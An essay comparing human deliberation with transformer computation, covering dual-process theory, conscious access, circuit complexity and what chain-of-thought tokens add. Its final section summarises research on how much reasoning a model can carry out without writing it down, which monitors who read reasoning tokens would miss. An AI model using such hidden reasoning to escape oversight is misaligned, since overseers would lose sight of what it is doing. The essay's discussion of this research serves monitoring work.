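# Serial computation or awareness: what deliberate reasoning adds to fast thought

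## What deliberation, awareness and a forward pass are

Deliberation is slow, effortful reasoning that goes one step at a time, such as working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 mentally. A person adds 4 and 17 to get 21, doubles 21 to get 42, then adds 7 to get 49. The numbers 21 and 42 appear in neither the question nor the answer, but the person has to work out each one and remember it briefly because the next step needs it. Two people could do unconnected sums, such as 4 + 17 and 2 + 7, at the same time because neither sum needs the other's result.

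Chaining means using the result of one mental operation as the input of the next. The serial depth of a computation is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. If each addition or multiplication counts as one operation, the sum above has a serial depth of three.

People are usually aware of what they are doing when they deliberate. Someone interrupted near the end of the sum can say that she had got to 42. Because steps and awareness occur together in ordinary human reasoning, it is hard to tell which of them is useful. Experiments in which people process something without being aware of it can help to separate the two. Language models can help too, because they carry out long chains of steps although nobody has established that they are aware of anything.

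### Fast and deliberate thinking

Psychologists who hold a dual-process theory divide thinking into Type 1, which is fast and intuitive, and Type 2, which is slow and reflective and corresponds to deliberation. The two are also known as System 1 and System 2. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) dropped those names, which Stanovich had introduced, because "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain, when Type 1 thinking involves many different automatic processes.

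A well-known puzzle shows the contrast. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? People often think of 10 cents at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which many people reach only by working it out. Evans and Stanovich favour an account in which Type 1 processing supplies a default answer that Type 2 processing may or may not override.

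The definition of Type 2 thinking is less settled. Theorists have described it as slow, serial, conscious, controlled, abstract and rule-based, and Type 1 thinking as the opposite in each respect. Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 thinking by only two features. It needs working memory, the small store in which people keep information for a few seconds while they use it, and it involves cognitive decoupling, which means holding a supposition apart from one's beliefs about how things are. They treat the other features, including "serial" and "conscious", as typical correlates, so their definition leaves open whether deliberation adds serial steps or awareness to fast thought. They decline to use consciousness as a criterion because, they say, its definitions are vague and disputed, and both types of thinking can have conscious and nonconscious aspects.

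Other psychologists doubt that there are two types. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, whom Evans and Stanovich quote, hold that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and that the features listed for each type do not consistently occur together. Six either-or features allow 64 combinations, but a strict two-type theory would allow only two of them. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays a related objection from Melnikoff and Bargh, based on the bat-and-ball problem. People's first answer, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, in that no experimental manipulation has changed it, but it is also intentional, because it comes only to someone who means to solve the problem. Evans and Stanovich reply to objections of this sort that no theory in psychology could meet a standard of perfect alignment, and that a single necessary and sufficient difference is enough.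 *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, counters that the model they end up with looks much like the single-process account they contest.

Some of the better evidence for a real difference comes from tasks that set logic against belief. In three experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 71 per cent of the time, and valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions only 56 per cent of the time. When later experimenters put participants under time pressure, or gave them a second task that loaded working memory, logical accuracy fell and belief influenced their answers more. Evans and Stanovich point out that if these conditions simply made the task harder, we would expect participants to guess, which would weaken the influence of both logic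 and belief. This is fair evidence that the logical answers depend on something that time pressure and memory load disrupt, though it does not show what that is.

### Awareness, and awareness of what

"Conscious" has two senses that people don't usually distinguish in ordinary speech. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or feeling the strain of a hard sum. Conscious access means that information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Someone who has worked out that the answer to a sum is 21 has conscious access to that number, because she can say it, write it down, double it, or notice that it is also her house number. Information has global availability when many different processes can use it in this way, including for new tasks.

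Authors differ on how closely the two senses are connected. Shea and Frith (2016), in *Dual-process theories and consciousness*, use "conscious" to mean both at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, go further and postulate that global availability is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. Their experiments do not directly test this proposal about what experience is.

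Experimenters can record what people experience only through their reports. Dehaene and Naccache treat these reports as primary data, but they do not assume that the reports describe the workings of the mind correctly. Their example is the split-brain patient, whose brain hemispheres are no longer connected. When the right hemisphere causes an action, the patient may give a plausible but entirely false explanation of it, in speech produced by the left hemisphere.

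It also matters what the person is aware of. In the sum, this could be the input (the figures on the page), an intermediate result (the 21) or the operation (whatever turned 4 and 17 into 21), and a person can be aware of one without the others. Most adults know that 4 and 17 make 21 but can say very little about how they got there. Shea and Frith think fast thinking is normally like this, with inputs and outputs usually conscious and the process between them, including any intermediate steps, unconscious. On their account, psychologists who call Type 1 thinking unconscious usually mean that people are unaware of the operation. In deliberation, people can also report the intermediate steps.

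Many experiments on awareness manipulate the input, usually by masking it. In *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes*, Dehaene calls masking perhaps the simplest way to study conscious access in healthy people. In one study he describes, the experimenters flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and then, after a variable delay, showed letters around the same spot. On every trial, participants decided whether the digit was larger or smaller than five and rated how visible it had been. Accuracy and visibility ratings both jumped when the delay reached about 50 milliseconds. Below that threshold, participants could still do better than chance on trials where they denied seeing the digit.

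In this kind of masking experiment, participants are aware of the operation, because they know they must compare a number with five and they prepare to do it. Dehaene's review suggests that almost everything people prepare for a stimulus they expect to see, including the rule for responding, also applies to a stimulus they do not see. Such an experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when someone is unaware of the operation, and it provides evidence about intermediate results only if the task requires them.

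Shea and Frith classify processing by whether it is automatic or deliberate and whether the information is conscious or nonconscious. They find clear examples of three of the four combinations. A person processes nonconscious information automatically when they correct a reach towards a target that moved during an eye movement, without noticing that it moved. Automatic processing of conscious information produces the 10-cent answer, and deliberate processing of conscious information can correct it. Shea and Frith know of hardly any reports of deliberate processing of nonconscious information.

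Shea and Frith suggest two explanations for this gap. Deliberation may simply work more easily on information that is already widely available, in which case there should be exceptions. Or deliberation may consist of short automatic steps, each producing a conscious result that the next step starts from. If so, awareness of intermediate results is part of deliberation, and the second task in the memory-load experiments may displace conscious contents without impairing the individual steps. Shea and Frith consider it an open empirical question which explanation is correct.

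### How a transformer works

A transformer is the kind of neural network on which large language models are based. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, the word "crookedly" ends in the tokens "ook" and "edly". At each position in the text the network keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. At the start this vector encodes little more than which token stands there. The network then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Part of each layer is attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions in the text. If h(t, ℓ) is the vector at position t after layer ℓ, then, leaving out much detail,

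h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + F_ℓ[h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1)],

where F_ℓ is whatever layer ℓ has learned to compute. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are its prediction of the next token.

A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers. The layers must run in order because each takes the previous layer's output as its input, but a layer can process the different positions of a given text in parallel. The number of layers is fixed, regardless of how hard the question is.

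The model makes a new pass for each token it writes. The program that runs it picks a token from the scores, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Only the chosen token carries information from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, although attention also lets each layer use the vectors that the layer below it computed at earlier positions. If the model writes "4 + 17 = 21" before it answers, the 21 becomes part of its input, and the doubling can start from there. Researchers call this intermediate text reasoning tokens or chain of thought.

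A model can also chain some steps without writing anything down, which is called latent reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave this same sum to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 49 correctly. At each layer, they ranked the words that the vector there disposes the model to produce. On a scale from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last, 21 reached the top of the list at around 71. 42 followed about eight points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. The researchers then intervened on the vectors and found that the same depths mattered causally for the answer. So a single forward pass can carry out a short chain of steps, with the results appearing in the order the arithmetic requires.

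A forward pass differs in some ways from a person doing the sum. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that loops of activity sustain information in the brain, whereas a transformer's forward pass runs in one direction only. They think this difference is narrowed because successive layers already perform serial computation and successive tokens form a loop for as long as the model keeps writing. They add that a transformer's attention can reach every earlier token equally well, which probably gives the model a very different sense of time from a person's. The model and the person may be more alike in their awareness of the operation. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had done so, much as a person can be sure of the 21 and wrong about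 where it came from.

### Two views of what deliberation adds

On the serial-depth view, deliberation helps because it can carry out more steps in sequence than one fast pass can. On the access view, it helps partly because its contents are consciously accessible, and more steps alone would not replace that access.

The access view can claim that awareness makes some problems easier to solve without claiming that it is necessary. Shea and Frith compare consciousness to the order of books on a shelf. A reader can find any book on a randomly ordered shelf, but arranging the books by subject and author makes many different searches easier. Similarly, they see no reason in principle why nonconscious information could not go through the same computational steps as conscious information, but they expect consciousness to make a range of computations easier, especially those that combine information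 from areas a person has not had to connect before. An experiment in which people manage one such task without awareness would count against the claim that awareness is necessary, but not against this weaker claim.

Both views are about function, and neither settles whether a system has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues define conscious access in purely functional terms and take no position on how it relates to subjective experience. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache instead expect the supposedly separate problem of experience to disappear once science has explained in enough detail how conscious information is processed. They suspect that the intuition that it will remain often comes from a leftover dualism. They also expect some critics to argue that a language model with a workspace and "obviously" no experience refutes their theory. Checking how well a person or a model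 does the sum could not settle that dispute.

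## The argument that deliberation adds serial depth

The serial-depth view rests on an argument that starts with people, brings in transformers, and then draws a conclusion about people:

1. Fast thought is a computation of bounded depth. It can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row.
2. Some problems need a longer chain of steps than that.
3. Deliberation supplies the extra steps by chaining fast operations.
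4. Reasoning tokens do the same for a transformer, and the explanation of why they help makes no appeal to awareness.
5. Therefore serial depth, and not awareness, explains what deliberation adds to fast thought.

Most people can't answer 17 × 24 at once. Someone might multiply 10 by 24 to get 240, 7 by 20 to get 140, and 7 by 4 to get 28. She then adds 140 and 28 to get 168, and adds that to 240 to get 408. Each of the five operations is easy. The hard part is doing them in a sensible order and remembering the results along the way. On the serial-depth view, deliberation contributes only this ordering and remembering.

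The writers who come closest to making this argument usually defend one or two of its premises, and several make claims about consciousness that do not fit its conclusion.

### Who has argued for it

In *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, Kaj Sotala argues that people do calculations like 17 × 24 by "chaining together Type 1 operations through Type 2 working memory". To show that this applies beyond arithmetic, he goes through the first ten System 2 activities that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman lists in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. For example, he describes counting the letter "a" on a page as quickly recognizing each "a" and keeping a running total in working memory. He relies on introspection for several of the ten, so the exercise shows that chaining can describe these activities but doesn't establish that the mind works this way.

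Sotala does not draw the argument's conclusion. Like Evans and Stanovich, he declines to define Type 2 thinking by consciousness, but he accepts that focusing attention on something involves keeping it in consciousness. He also takes his account of arithmetic from Dehaene, a leading defender of the access view.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, brought the same vocabulary into machine learning. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces the project of building System 2 into neural networks to a lecture he gave in 2019. In his slides for NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference, Bengio lists "sequential" and "conscious" as separate features of System 2 and does not indicate which of them makes it useful. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton combined the two when they described tasks that people solve with "a deliberate sequence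 of steps which we attend to consciously". Later in the article, they mention only the sequence of steps.

Bengio's newspaper article *AI can learn to think before it speaks* (2024) discusses OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to produce long chains of thought, without mentioning consciousness. He says the model has "internal deliberation" and links its better results to the extra time it spends on an answer. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American students, o1 scored 83 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. The two models also differed in their training, so this gap does not measure the effect of extra steps alone. Bengio explains the gain here as the serial-depth view does, though a newspaper article is too little evidence to infer that he has changed his theory.

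Bengio's fuller account of human thought is different. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) adopts the theory that the brain has many specialised modules, which mostly work in parallel, and a global workspace, a small hub that broadcasts selected information to all of them. A module has to go through the hub to send information to an arbitrary other module. The hub holds very few elements at a time, so a piece of reasoning usually takes several rounds, and Goyal and Bengio say this is why System 2 is so sequential. On this account, having to work in sequence is a drawback of the small hub. The benefit they emphasise is that many modules can read the hub's contents, which lets people combine pieces of knowledge in new ways. This emphasis is much closer to the access view.

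The three multiplications in the method above for 17 × 24 do not depend on each other, so the method has a serial depth of three: multiply, add, add. A person still does all five operations one after another, because she can't do three multiplications at once. Part of the slowness of deliberation therefore comes from this limit, and the time a person takes is a poor measure of the serial depth a problem needs.

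Writers on reasoning models tend to describe deliberation as a series of steps, without mentioning consciousness. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that language models are moving from System 1 towards step-by-step System 2 reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, supply the theory for the premise about reasoning tokens. They explain that without such tokens, the number of layers limits how many serial computations a transformer can do, and that writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to T. They draw no conclusion about human awareness.

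*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* goes further and denies that a language model has a System 2 at all. It argues that a written chain of thought helps because it holds intermediate results where the model can attend to them, but that the same fast generator produces every step. The article adds that people may have no System 2 either, if the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are right. This would suit the serial-depth view, because if deliberation is only a fast process run repeatedly, the repetition is plausibly what it adds. However, Claude Opus 4.5 chained the three steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 within one forward pass, so the article overstates its case when it says that models fail to compose steps internally.

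### How deep fast human thought is

A transformer's depth is easy to find because its designers chose the number of layers. For people, researchers have to estimate it from the speed of neurons. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to do anything, and that people carry out quite complex behaviour in a few hundred milliseconds. Such behaviour can therefore involve no more than about a hundred steps in a row, however many neurons work side by side. If a person answers after a time T, and each neural step takes at least a time τ, the depth D of the computation obeys

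D ≤ T / τ.

With T at 500 milliseconds and τ at 5 milliseconds, D is at most 100.

Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, arrived at a smaller number in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (2015). A human neuron, he wrote, fires at most 100 times per second, so it can fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second. He inferred that a large neural network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in that time. He added that this "is not scientific fact", since real neurons may be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones.

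The figure of ten has another problem. In a chain of ten different neurons, each has to fire only once, so the time per step is the delay between one neuron and the next, which can be shorter than the 10 milliseconds that Sutskever's firing rate implies. Engineering practice also gives little support for ten layers. In the same year, Sutskever told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that the best vision networks got deeper every year and had reached about 25 computational steps. By 2021 the most common network of the leading type had 50 layers, according to Bengio and colleagues. A ten-layer network that sees as well as a person does in a tenth of a second might still exist, even if no one has managed to train it. But these numbers make it hard to treat a layer and a neural step as the same unit.

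Experiments on rapid visual categorisation give some direct evidence that fast perception is shallow. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and two colleagues flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond only when a photograph contained an animal. Electrical activity at the scalp began to differ between animal and non-animal photographs after about 150 milliseconds. A signal has to pass through the retina and several visual areas in that time, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth. Many neuroscientists conclude that the brain does much of this work in a feedforward sweep, the first wave of activity to pass from the eye up through the visual areas. This sweep is perhaps the brain process most like a forward pass.

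Recognition is only a small part of fast thought, however. Recognising a dog and thinking of "10 cents" are both fast in the psychologists' sense, but the experiment gives no figure for the second. Goyal and Bengio say that unconscious processing can take as little as about 100 milliseconds, while controlled thought typically takes seconds. At 5 milliseconds a step, an intuitive answer that takes a second could involve up to 200 steps.

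The main objection to comparing fast thought with a forward pass is that the brain is recurrent. Higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, and neurons within an area affect each other, so the same neurons can take part in many successive steps. Depth is then limited only by the available time, not by the number of areas. A transformer has to write a token to get more steps, but a brain can keep going, and at 10 milliseconds a step it can take a thousand steps in ten seconds.

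The premise that fast thought has bounded depth still holds despite this objection, but only because fast thought is brief, and it no longer explains why people need to deliberate. If a recurrent brain can keep computing, it could in principle work on 17 × 24 for five seconds and reach 408 without any conscious intermediate result. Most people find that waiting does not help and that they have to work through the intermediate results, 240 and 168. Something other than lack of time must therefore prevent their fast processes from linking these steps on their own.

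A defender of the serial-depth view therefore has to say what prevents it. Goyal and Bengio answer that modules can exchange arbitrary results only through the workspace, but then the chain depends on what the access view considers important. The defender could reply that the chain needs only some store for its results, whether or not the person is aware of what is in it. This reply is coherent, but the speed of neurons is no evidence for it.

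Some people think the brain sometimes keeps working on a problem without their awareness. Educating Silicon's *System 3 thinking* (2025) describes struggling with a problem for hours or days, then having the answer appear while walking the dog or washing the dishes. The author calls this "System 3" and attributes it to unconscious processing. If the brain works through a long chain of steps during the walk, then serial depth needs neither awareness nor deliberation. That would support the argument's conclusion but undermine its premise that deliberation supplies the chain. The evidence is introspective, though, and the author is unsure whether everyone has such experiences. The person may simply have stopped repeating a bad approach, after which the right answer was only a step or two away, or she may have thought about the problem briefly during the walk and forgotten.

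### From transformers to people

Even if reasoning tokens help transformers purely by adding serial depth, and transformers are aware of nothing, awareness might still help people reason. Fish can take in oxygen without lungs, but people still need lungs to do so. Similarly, a transformer without awareness could show that not every system needs awareness to gain from reasoning in steps, but it would not show how people get that gain.

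Even the limited result depends on transformers not being aware, which nobody has established. A more serious difficulty is that a token the model has written is available to every later forward pass, so the model can repeat it, use it in a sum, compare it with something else or correct it. In functional terms, this is much like conscious access to an intermediate result. Reasoning tokens therefore give a transformer both more steps and more widely available results, as deliberation does for a person. Li and colleagues can explain the gain without mentioning awareness, but the system they describe has both depth and access. A better test would use a model that carries out a long chain of steps while most of its processes have no access to the intermediate results.

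A reasoning model and a deliberating person may also not be doing the same thing. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) says researchers still debate whether computation at answering time fully captures what psychologists mean by System 2. The paper uses the term for its own models as a convenient umbrella, and suggests that the human version has far greater depth and complexity. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) accepts that models trained to reason do deliberate, "as a learned disposition rather than as a response to instruction". But it argues that they have no mechanism for deciding which of their internal activations deserve deliberate processing, and that they stop processing between queries. People choose what to think about, and often return to a problem without being asked. If awareness contributes to that choice, an experiment in which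 someone gives the model a problem would not detect the contribution.

Similarities between people and models support the inference, since a shared pattern of success and failure may have a shared cause. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* mentions that on tasks where thinking in words makes people do worse, it also makes models do worse. This parallel is suggestive because it covers the harm that reasoning does as well as the benefit. But it fits either view, because putting a problem into words changes both the steps that a person or model takes and the information available for the next step.

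Differences in reasoning ability between people are equally hard to interpret. The Brains Blog's *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)* reports that researchers trace them to a few factors. One is fluid intelligence, the general ability to solve new problems, which the post attributes entirely to working memory. On the serial-depth view, a better working memory helps because it can sustain a longer chain of steps, while on the access view it helps because it keeps more information consciously accessible. Another factor is a disposition to be reflective. An account that mentions only the capacity for more steps has trouble explaining this factor, because a person can have that capacity and not use it.

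### Three conclusions of different strength

"Depth, not awareness, explains the gain" could mean three things, each of which rules out more of the access view than the one before.

The weakest claim is that depth is necessary, meaning that deliberation would not help if it did not lengthen the chain of steps. Most defenders of the access view could agree. To refute it, experimenters would need to find a gain from deliberation without a longer chain. For example, someone could spend ten seconds making several independent guesses and then pick the most frequent one. This adds computation but hardly any depth, so if it improved their answers as much as reasoning step by step does, depth would not be necessary for the gain.

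The bat-and-ball problem is a difficult case for this argument. The solution is short, requiring only that one subtract $1 from $1.10 and halve the remaining 10 cents. For many people, the obstacle seems to be the tempting first answer rather than the length of the calculation. A defender could correctly reply that doubting and checking the first answer are additional steps. But if every act of slow thinking counts as added depth, no experiment could show that deliberation helps without adding depth. Researchers have to decide what counts as a step, and how many steps a problem needs, before they look at who solves it.

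A stronger conclusion is that extra steps produce the whole gain without any contribution from conscious access, which directly contradicts the access view. Taken literally, this is false, because the steps also have to be the right ones. Sotala points out that a person could learn to replace 4 with 5 whenever she thinks "2 + 2 = 4", and a longer chain would not help her. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with enough intermediate steps can represent certain computations, but this does not guarantee that training will produce one that carries them out. A more defensible version holds that extra steps are enough if the system does each operation correctly, chooses a suitable next one and passes the results on intact.

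Experimenters could test this version by having people carry out the same chain of steps under two conditions, with equal accuracy at each step but with the intermediate results consciously accessible in only one condition. If the gain appeared only in that condition, depth would not be sufficient. A model would also be a counterexample if it completed a long enough chain correctly but failed to use the outcome in a new task until researchers made the intermediate results available to more of its internal processes.

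The strongest conclusion is that awareness accompanies human deliberation but contributes nothing to it. This does not follow even if serial depth is sufficient for deliberation, because people might use awareness to choose each next step even if some other system could choose it just as well without awareness. The conclusion also contradicts Shea and Frith's modest proposal that consciousness makes certain computations easier. A single well-controlled task would refute the conclusion if people became slower or less accurate when they lost awareness of an intermediate result that was otherwise still present and usable.

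Such a task is difficult to design. Masking a stimulus usually weakens its signal in the brain as well as removing awareness of it, so either could cause a fall in performance. Experimenters would have to compare trials in which people report seeing the stimulus with trials in which they don't, with the signal equally strong in both. The task would also need at least two chained operations.

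## What serial depth is and which problems need it

The serial-depth argument assumes that some problems need a longer chain of steps than fast thought can carry out. This is hard to establish, because someone may always find a method with a shorter chain. A person who adds eight numbers one at a time does seven additions in a row. She could instead add them in four pairs, add the four results in two pairs, and then add the last two. That still takes seven additions, but the longest chain has only three. The serial depth of a problem is the depth of the shallowest method that solves it, so a method with a long chain is little evidence that the problem needs one.

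### Circuits and four classes of problem

Complexity theorists study depth using circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate takes in bits (0s and 1s) from the input or from earlier gates and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth determines how long the circuit takes, and the size determines how much total work it does.

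Depth means little without a limit on size, because any yes-or-no question about n bits has a very shallow circuit that works like a lookup table, with a separate part for each possible input. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, which for 100 bits is more than 10³⁰. Theorists therefore usually allow only circuits of polynomial size, in which the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and ask how depth must grow with n.

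*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes four classes of problem relevant here. AC0 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a constant depth, however long the input is. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. For example, such a circuit can check whether two strings of bits are identical by comparing each pair of corresponding bits at the same time and feeding the results into one AND gate.

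TC0 is the same as AC0 except that its circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make counting possible, so a TC0 circuit can determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Theorists have proved that no AC0 circuit can do this for strings of every length. TC0 circuits can also multiply two numbers of any length.

The other two classes limit memory and time instead of depth. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of n, which is enough to keep track of a few positions in the input. One such problem is deciding whether two stations on a railway map are connected when every line runs in both directions. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps in n. One example is circuit evaluation, which is computing a circuit's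 output from a description of the circuit and its input.

Each class contains the one before it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ L ⊆ P.

Theorists have proved only that the first two differ. Nearly all expect P to be much larger than TC0, but nobody has proved that the two differ. If they were equal, every problem in P would have a constant-depth solution, and none would need a chain of steps that grows with the input.

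Multiplication is an awkward case for the serial-depth view. It is in TC0, which means that shallow circuits can do it, so the problem itself does not require a long chain of steps. Yet most people have to work out 17 × 24 step by step. A defender can reply that people have no such circuit in their heads and have to build the product from the operations they do have. That is plausible, but then the depth a person needs depends on what her fast processes have learned to do as well as on the problem.

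### Five cups and a thousand swaps

Someone lines up five cups and swaps two of them at a time, 1,024 times. The obvious way to find where each cup ends up is to follow the cups through the swaps in order. This takes 1,024 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before.

A much shallower method combines the swaps with each other before applying them to the cups. Suppose the first swap exchanges the cups in positions 1 and 2, and the second exchanges those in positions 2 and 3. Together they move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the one in position 2 to position 1, and the one in position 3 to position 2. We can work out this combined rule without knowing which cup is where. So 512 helpers could each combine two neighbouring swaps at the same time, 256 helpers could then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, 10 rounds produce a single rule for the whole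 sequence.

The method shortens the chain but saves almost no work, because the helpers still combine rules 1,023 times in all. A person working alone would gain nothing from it, because she can combine only one pair at a time, just as she can do only one of the multiplications in 17 × 24 at a time.

The number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. This growth rate puts the cup problem in a class called NC1, which contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input size. In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking five objects in this way is among the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 circuits could do it, they could solve everything in NC1. Most theorists think they cannot, but this too is unproved.

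Circuit evaluation seems to resist this kind of shortening. The helpers can combine swaps compactly because five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, and a list of five positions can describe any sequence of swaps, however long. One could also combine neighbouring layers of a circuit before knowing the input, but the combined rule may take an enormous amount of space to write down, because 100 wires between two layers can carry 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns.

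Nobody has found a way around this for circuits in general. If circuit evaluation had a polynomial-size method whose depth grew only as some power of log n, every problem in P would have one too. Theorists write this as NC = P and doubt that it is true. Circuit evaluation is therefore a much better example of a problem that needs a long chain than the cups are, although the evidence is still a widely held conjecture and decades of failed attempts.

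### What reasoning tokens and extra layers add in theory

To compare transformers with circuits, theorists hold the number of layers fixed and let the input length n grow. They often assume log precision, which means that each number the network stores gets a few more bits whenever the input length doubles. The table gives the main results under this assumption.

| What the transformer can use | What it can solve | What has to be true for this to go beyond TC0 |
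|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of layers and no reasoning tokens | Only problems in TC0 | Does not go beyond it |
| Reasoning tokens proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 | Does not go beyond it |
| Reasoning tokens proportional to n | At least every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups | TC0 ≠ NC1 (unproved) |
| Polynomially many reasoning tokens | Exactly the problems in P | TC0 ≠ P (unproved) |
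| No reasoning tokens, but layers proportional to log n | At least the five cups and the question of whether a route joins two points in a network | TC0 ≠ NC1 (unproved) |

The second row holds even though a few reasoning tokens would seem to add a few serial steps. Li and colleagues proved it by showing that a circuit can try every text the model might have written. If each token is one of two symbols and the model writes ten of them, there are only 1,024 possible texts. The circuit checks them all at once, finds the one the model would have produced, and takes its answer from that text. With about log n tokens, the number of possible texts is still polynomial in n, so the circuit does not become too large.

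With about n tokens this shortcut fails, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with n. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer can then use its tokens as memory. In the cup problem, it writes one token per swap to record the current arrangement, and the next forward pass reads that token and the next swap.

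They extend the method to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records what the machine has just written and which way it has moved. To read a position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the token that records the last write there. One token per machine step is enough, so a transformer can solve any problem in P with polynomially many tokens.

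These constructions need a somewhat idealised transformer. Attention must divide its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignore the rest. In the Turing machine construction, each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. The network must also be able to select part of a vector before rescaling it. The upper limits in the table do not need these last two assumptions.

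Li and colleagues instead simulate a circuit directly. Each reasoning token gives the value of one gate. To produce the next token, the transformer looks up the values of the next gate's inputs and combines them. Later passes can read the result in their first layer, so the transformer's full depth is available again for further work. T tokens are therefore enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, if T is polynomial in n.

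This theorem concerns the size of the circuit, so the model uses a token for every gate, even for gates that could be evaluated in parallel. Li and colleagues also let the transformer's weights vary with input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use a single transformer for all lengths.

Actual models store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer with such constant precision can solve only problems in AC0 without reasoning tokens. It therefore cannot tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even once the string is long enough. It can if it writes one reasoning token per digit, recording whether the count so far is odd or even, provided that its vectors get slightly longer as the input does. This proves, without relying on any conjecture, that reasoning tokens add computational power to this kind of transformer. Nobody has proved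 the same for transformers with log precision.

More layers can also help. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study transformers that repeat the same block of layers, with the number of repetitions growing as log n. Such a transformer can combine swaps in pairs, as the helpers do. Given enough blank positions to store intermediate results, it can also find out whether a route joins two points in a network. It first works out which points are within one link of each other, then doubles that distance each round. But even these transformers cannot solve circuit evaluation unless NC = P.

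Increasing the number of layers with log n therefore achieves something that adding the same number of tokens probably cannot. A layer works on every position at once and passes on a long vector at each, whereas a token is a single choice from a vocabulary. Google's Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one token carries at most 18 bits. The serial-depth view therefore has to consider how much information each step can pass to the next, as well as the number of steps, which brings it closer to questions about access.

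### Why the theorems do not settle a particular prompt

These theorems limit what a fixed transformer can do as inputs grow without bound. They imply that it will eventually fail on some long inputs, but don't establish how long those inputs have to be. A given prompt may well be short enough for the transformer to handle, or an easy case of a hard problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper gives a usable estimate for the cups. A transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can track n swaps in a single pass, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. By this formula, 45 layers are enough for 1,024 swaps, and 80 are enough for more than 200,000. So a large model could in principle follow, without reasoning tokens, any sequence of swaps that a person is likely to write down, even if the problem lies outside TC0.

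Training may not find such a solution, but a proof that no weights can work also applies to trained models. To see how much depth helps in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the cup problem. Adding about five layers doubled the sequence length a network could handle with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Doubling the width of the vectors in a six-layer network let it handle only about seven more moves. These were small networks trained on one task, but the results fit the theory well.

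### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, try to quantify the depth of particular models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They want to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, since people who monitor models by reading their reasoning tokens would miss it. They are particularly interested in planning. Shallow circuits probably also cannot solve, in general, the problem of choosing a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance, so a model with limited depth should struggle to do much of it within one forward pass.

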